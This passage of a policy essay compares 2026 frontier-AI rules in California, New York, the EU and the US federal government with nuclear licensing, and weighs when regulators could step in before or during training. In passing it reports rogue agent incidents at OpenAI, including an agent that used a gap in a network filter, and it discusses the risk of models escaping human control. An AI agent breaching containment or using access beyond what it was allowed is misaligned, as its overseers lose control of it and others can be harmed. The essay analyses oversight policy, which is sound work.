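California may soon go further. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the rogue AI incidents in September 2026 by ordering new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan before they began training. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Until those steps produce binding rules, what California requires before release is still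 mostly description and reporting.

### New York and the European Union

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to California's law before signing it that December. The signed act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but it gives the state no general power to approve training runs.

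The EU AI Act can apply earlier. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10²⁵ operations, and it usually knows this when it reserves the chips. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips together do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run would pass the European threshold after about three days and California's after about 29. Both laws also take the company's plans into account, so either can apply before the run reaches its threshold. However, notifying the Commission does not stop the run, and the company need not wait for a reply.

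Companies that build such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to run lighter tests at set points during its life. They send the AI Office a report on the model around the time it goes on the market. They also promise to report theft of the weights within five days even if no one is hurt, a case that California's definition leaves out.

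These duties mostly depend on whether a company intends to sell the model in Europe. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires companies to address risks that arise from development. If a model will go on sale, the AI Office can ask how the company handled those risks. It would have much less power over a model like OpenAI's prototype, which the company never meant to release. A company could also keep its strongest model out of Europe and use it to build the next one.

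The Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model. These powers give companies a strong reason to take their duties seriously, but withdrawing a model does not affect a copy stolen during training.

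### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) says the order aims to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation. The order's main mechanism is a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

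The order applies later in a model's development than President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about training they were planning or carrying out, and to report the results of their safety tests. Under the new order, officials may first see a model when it is ready to launch.

The review may not be voluntary in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes an analysis that calls the result licensing in practice, although the order disclaims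 any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without a published standard, companies can hardly prepare for the review during training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies earlier in development, starting with training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether models break into systems they should not access. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator checks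 them again. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

This covers the period in which OpenAI's agents went wrong. The layers also address a weakness, since seven of the twelve companies SaferAI scored had not committed to internal audits. But the reports stay inside the company, and the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation.

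The companies have accepted a 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor can check whether a company's monitors work as the company says they do, but the accord leaves the company to decide whether it should be training the model at all.

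### Proposals to block or pause development

Anthropic's proposals have steadily moved to earlier stages of a model's life cycle. In June 2026, Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company was showing lawmakers by October. The bill would let the government block a model's release if it found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

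These figures match SB 53's, but the word "imminent" could make the power to block a release hard to use. A model may give thousands of people a useful skill without anyone knowing who will misuse it or when. That power would also have been useless against OpenAI's prototype.

Six weeks later, Amodei proposed five principles that went much further. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Sensitive details would go to independent evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would have to test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The main change from October was that the government could block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as releases if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public (quoted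 in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

The remaining principles concern embedded evaluators, a waiting period before new models help build later ones, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement that grew out of the June order. The outline does not specify how much evidence an official would need to stop a training run whose model does not exist yet.

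Mowshowitz quotes two further conditions from the essay. States should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Liability applies at any stage, so it would cover Hugging Face's losses even though OpenAI never released the model. Mowshowitz agrees with both conditions but thinks liability alone would not give companies the right incentives, because no company could pay for the worst outcomes and a lawsuit comes after the harm.

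Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill in September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would apply before training, when a company can still avoid creating the dangerous model. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill's definitions cover systems already in use. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

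Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the prospects for legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any regulation and that an override is unlikely. These proposals show what early control might look like, but for now no company has to follow them.

### How nuclear licensing compares

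A government can require permission much earlier, as the United States does for nuclear power. Under the traditional procedure, a company applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a construction permit and submits a preliminary safety analysis. The commission's staff and an independent advisory committee review the analysis, and the commission holds a public hearing. When the plant is nearly finished, the company needs a separate operating licence, based on a final analysis, before it can load fuel. Government inspectors then work at the plant. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and get the commission's agreement before restarting it.

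| Feature | Could it work for a training run? |
|---|---|
| Permission before construction | Yes, for security, containment and stopping plans, which exist before the run |
| Safety analysis of the design | Only partly, because nobody can work out a model's abilities from its plan |
| Separate permission to operate | Yes, but it would have to come before internal use and risky tests, well ahead of release |
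| Shutdown at set limits, with the regulator's consent to restart | Yes, if staff can measure the limits on a checkpoint |
| Inspectors on site | Yes, with legal powers that today's embedded evaluators lack |
| Control of the fuel | Only partly, because the same chips do ordinary work |
| Reviews that last a year or more | No |

The rule on restarting would change current practice most. A regulator would have had to accept the new safeguards before OpenAI resumed its largest run in August. The regulator might have missed the gap in the network filter that an agent used in September, but OpenAI would have had to explain its reasoning to someone who was not losing money during the delay.

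AI development differs from nuclear power in when the danger begins. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so the government can inspect the finished plant before the main danger begins, whereas an AI model becomes dangerous while the company is still building it. A regulator that copied the nuclear procedure, with its final review before operation, could end up with something close to a deployment-only rule. The stricter check has to come before the company has a checkpoint worth stealing and before it gives agents tools.

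There is weaker evidence about the risks of a planned AI model than about those of a reactor. Engineers know how a reactor's parts behave and can calculate much of what will happen when one fails. A company planning a training run relies on forecasts, which have often been too low. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) names nuclear power among the industries in which operators carry out regular, extensive risk assessments, but recommends that AI policymakers encourage risk management practices to develop quickly and be revised constantly instead of fixing detailed rules now. This is a good argument against writing a permanent list of tests into law, but it is less persuasive against requiring permission, since an agency can revise its tests as the science improves.

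Nuclear reviews are also far too slow for AI. To speed them up, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to decide on new reactors within 18 months. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, so the best models would handle tasks 32 times as long as when the developer applied. Developers also start many smaller runs, change the training tasks mid-run and build several models on one base, so a regulator that had to approve each change would soon have a long queue.

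Nuclear regulation partly solves this by letting a plant's operator make changes without new approval if they would not raise the risk of an accident more than minimally. A government could license a company's training environment once and allow any run that stayed within agreed limits on ability, tools and internet access. In the grid example, the licence might cover every run until a checkpoint entered five of the twenty mock networks. The company would then have to stop and show that its security was ready for a stronger model. This would avoid most of the delay, but the regulator would depend on the company's tests to know when a model had reached five. Inspectors would therefore need access to checkpoints and the power to test them.

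Enforcement would be harder for AI training than for reactors. A reactor needs uranium, a large site and years of building work, all difficult to hide. A training run needs only chips that are also used for permitted work, so officials would have to inspect the company's records, as they would to verify a pause, and employ people who could understand them.
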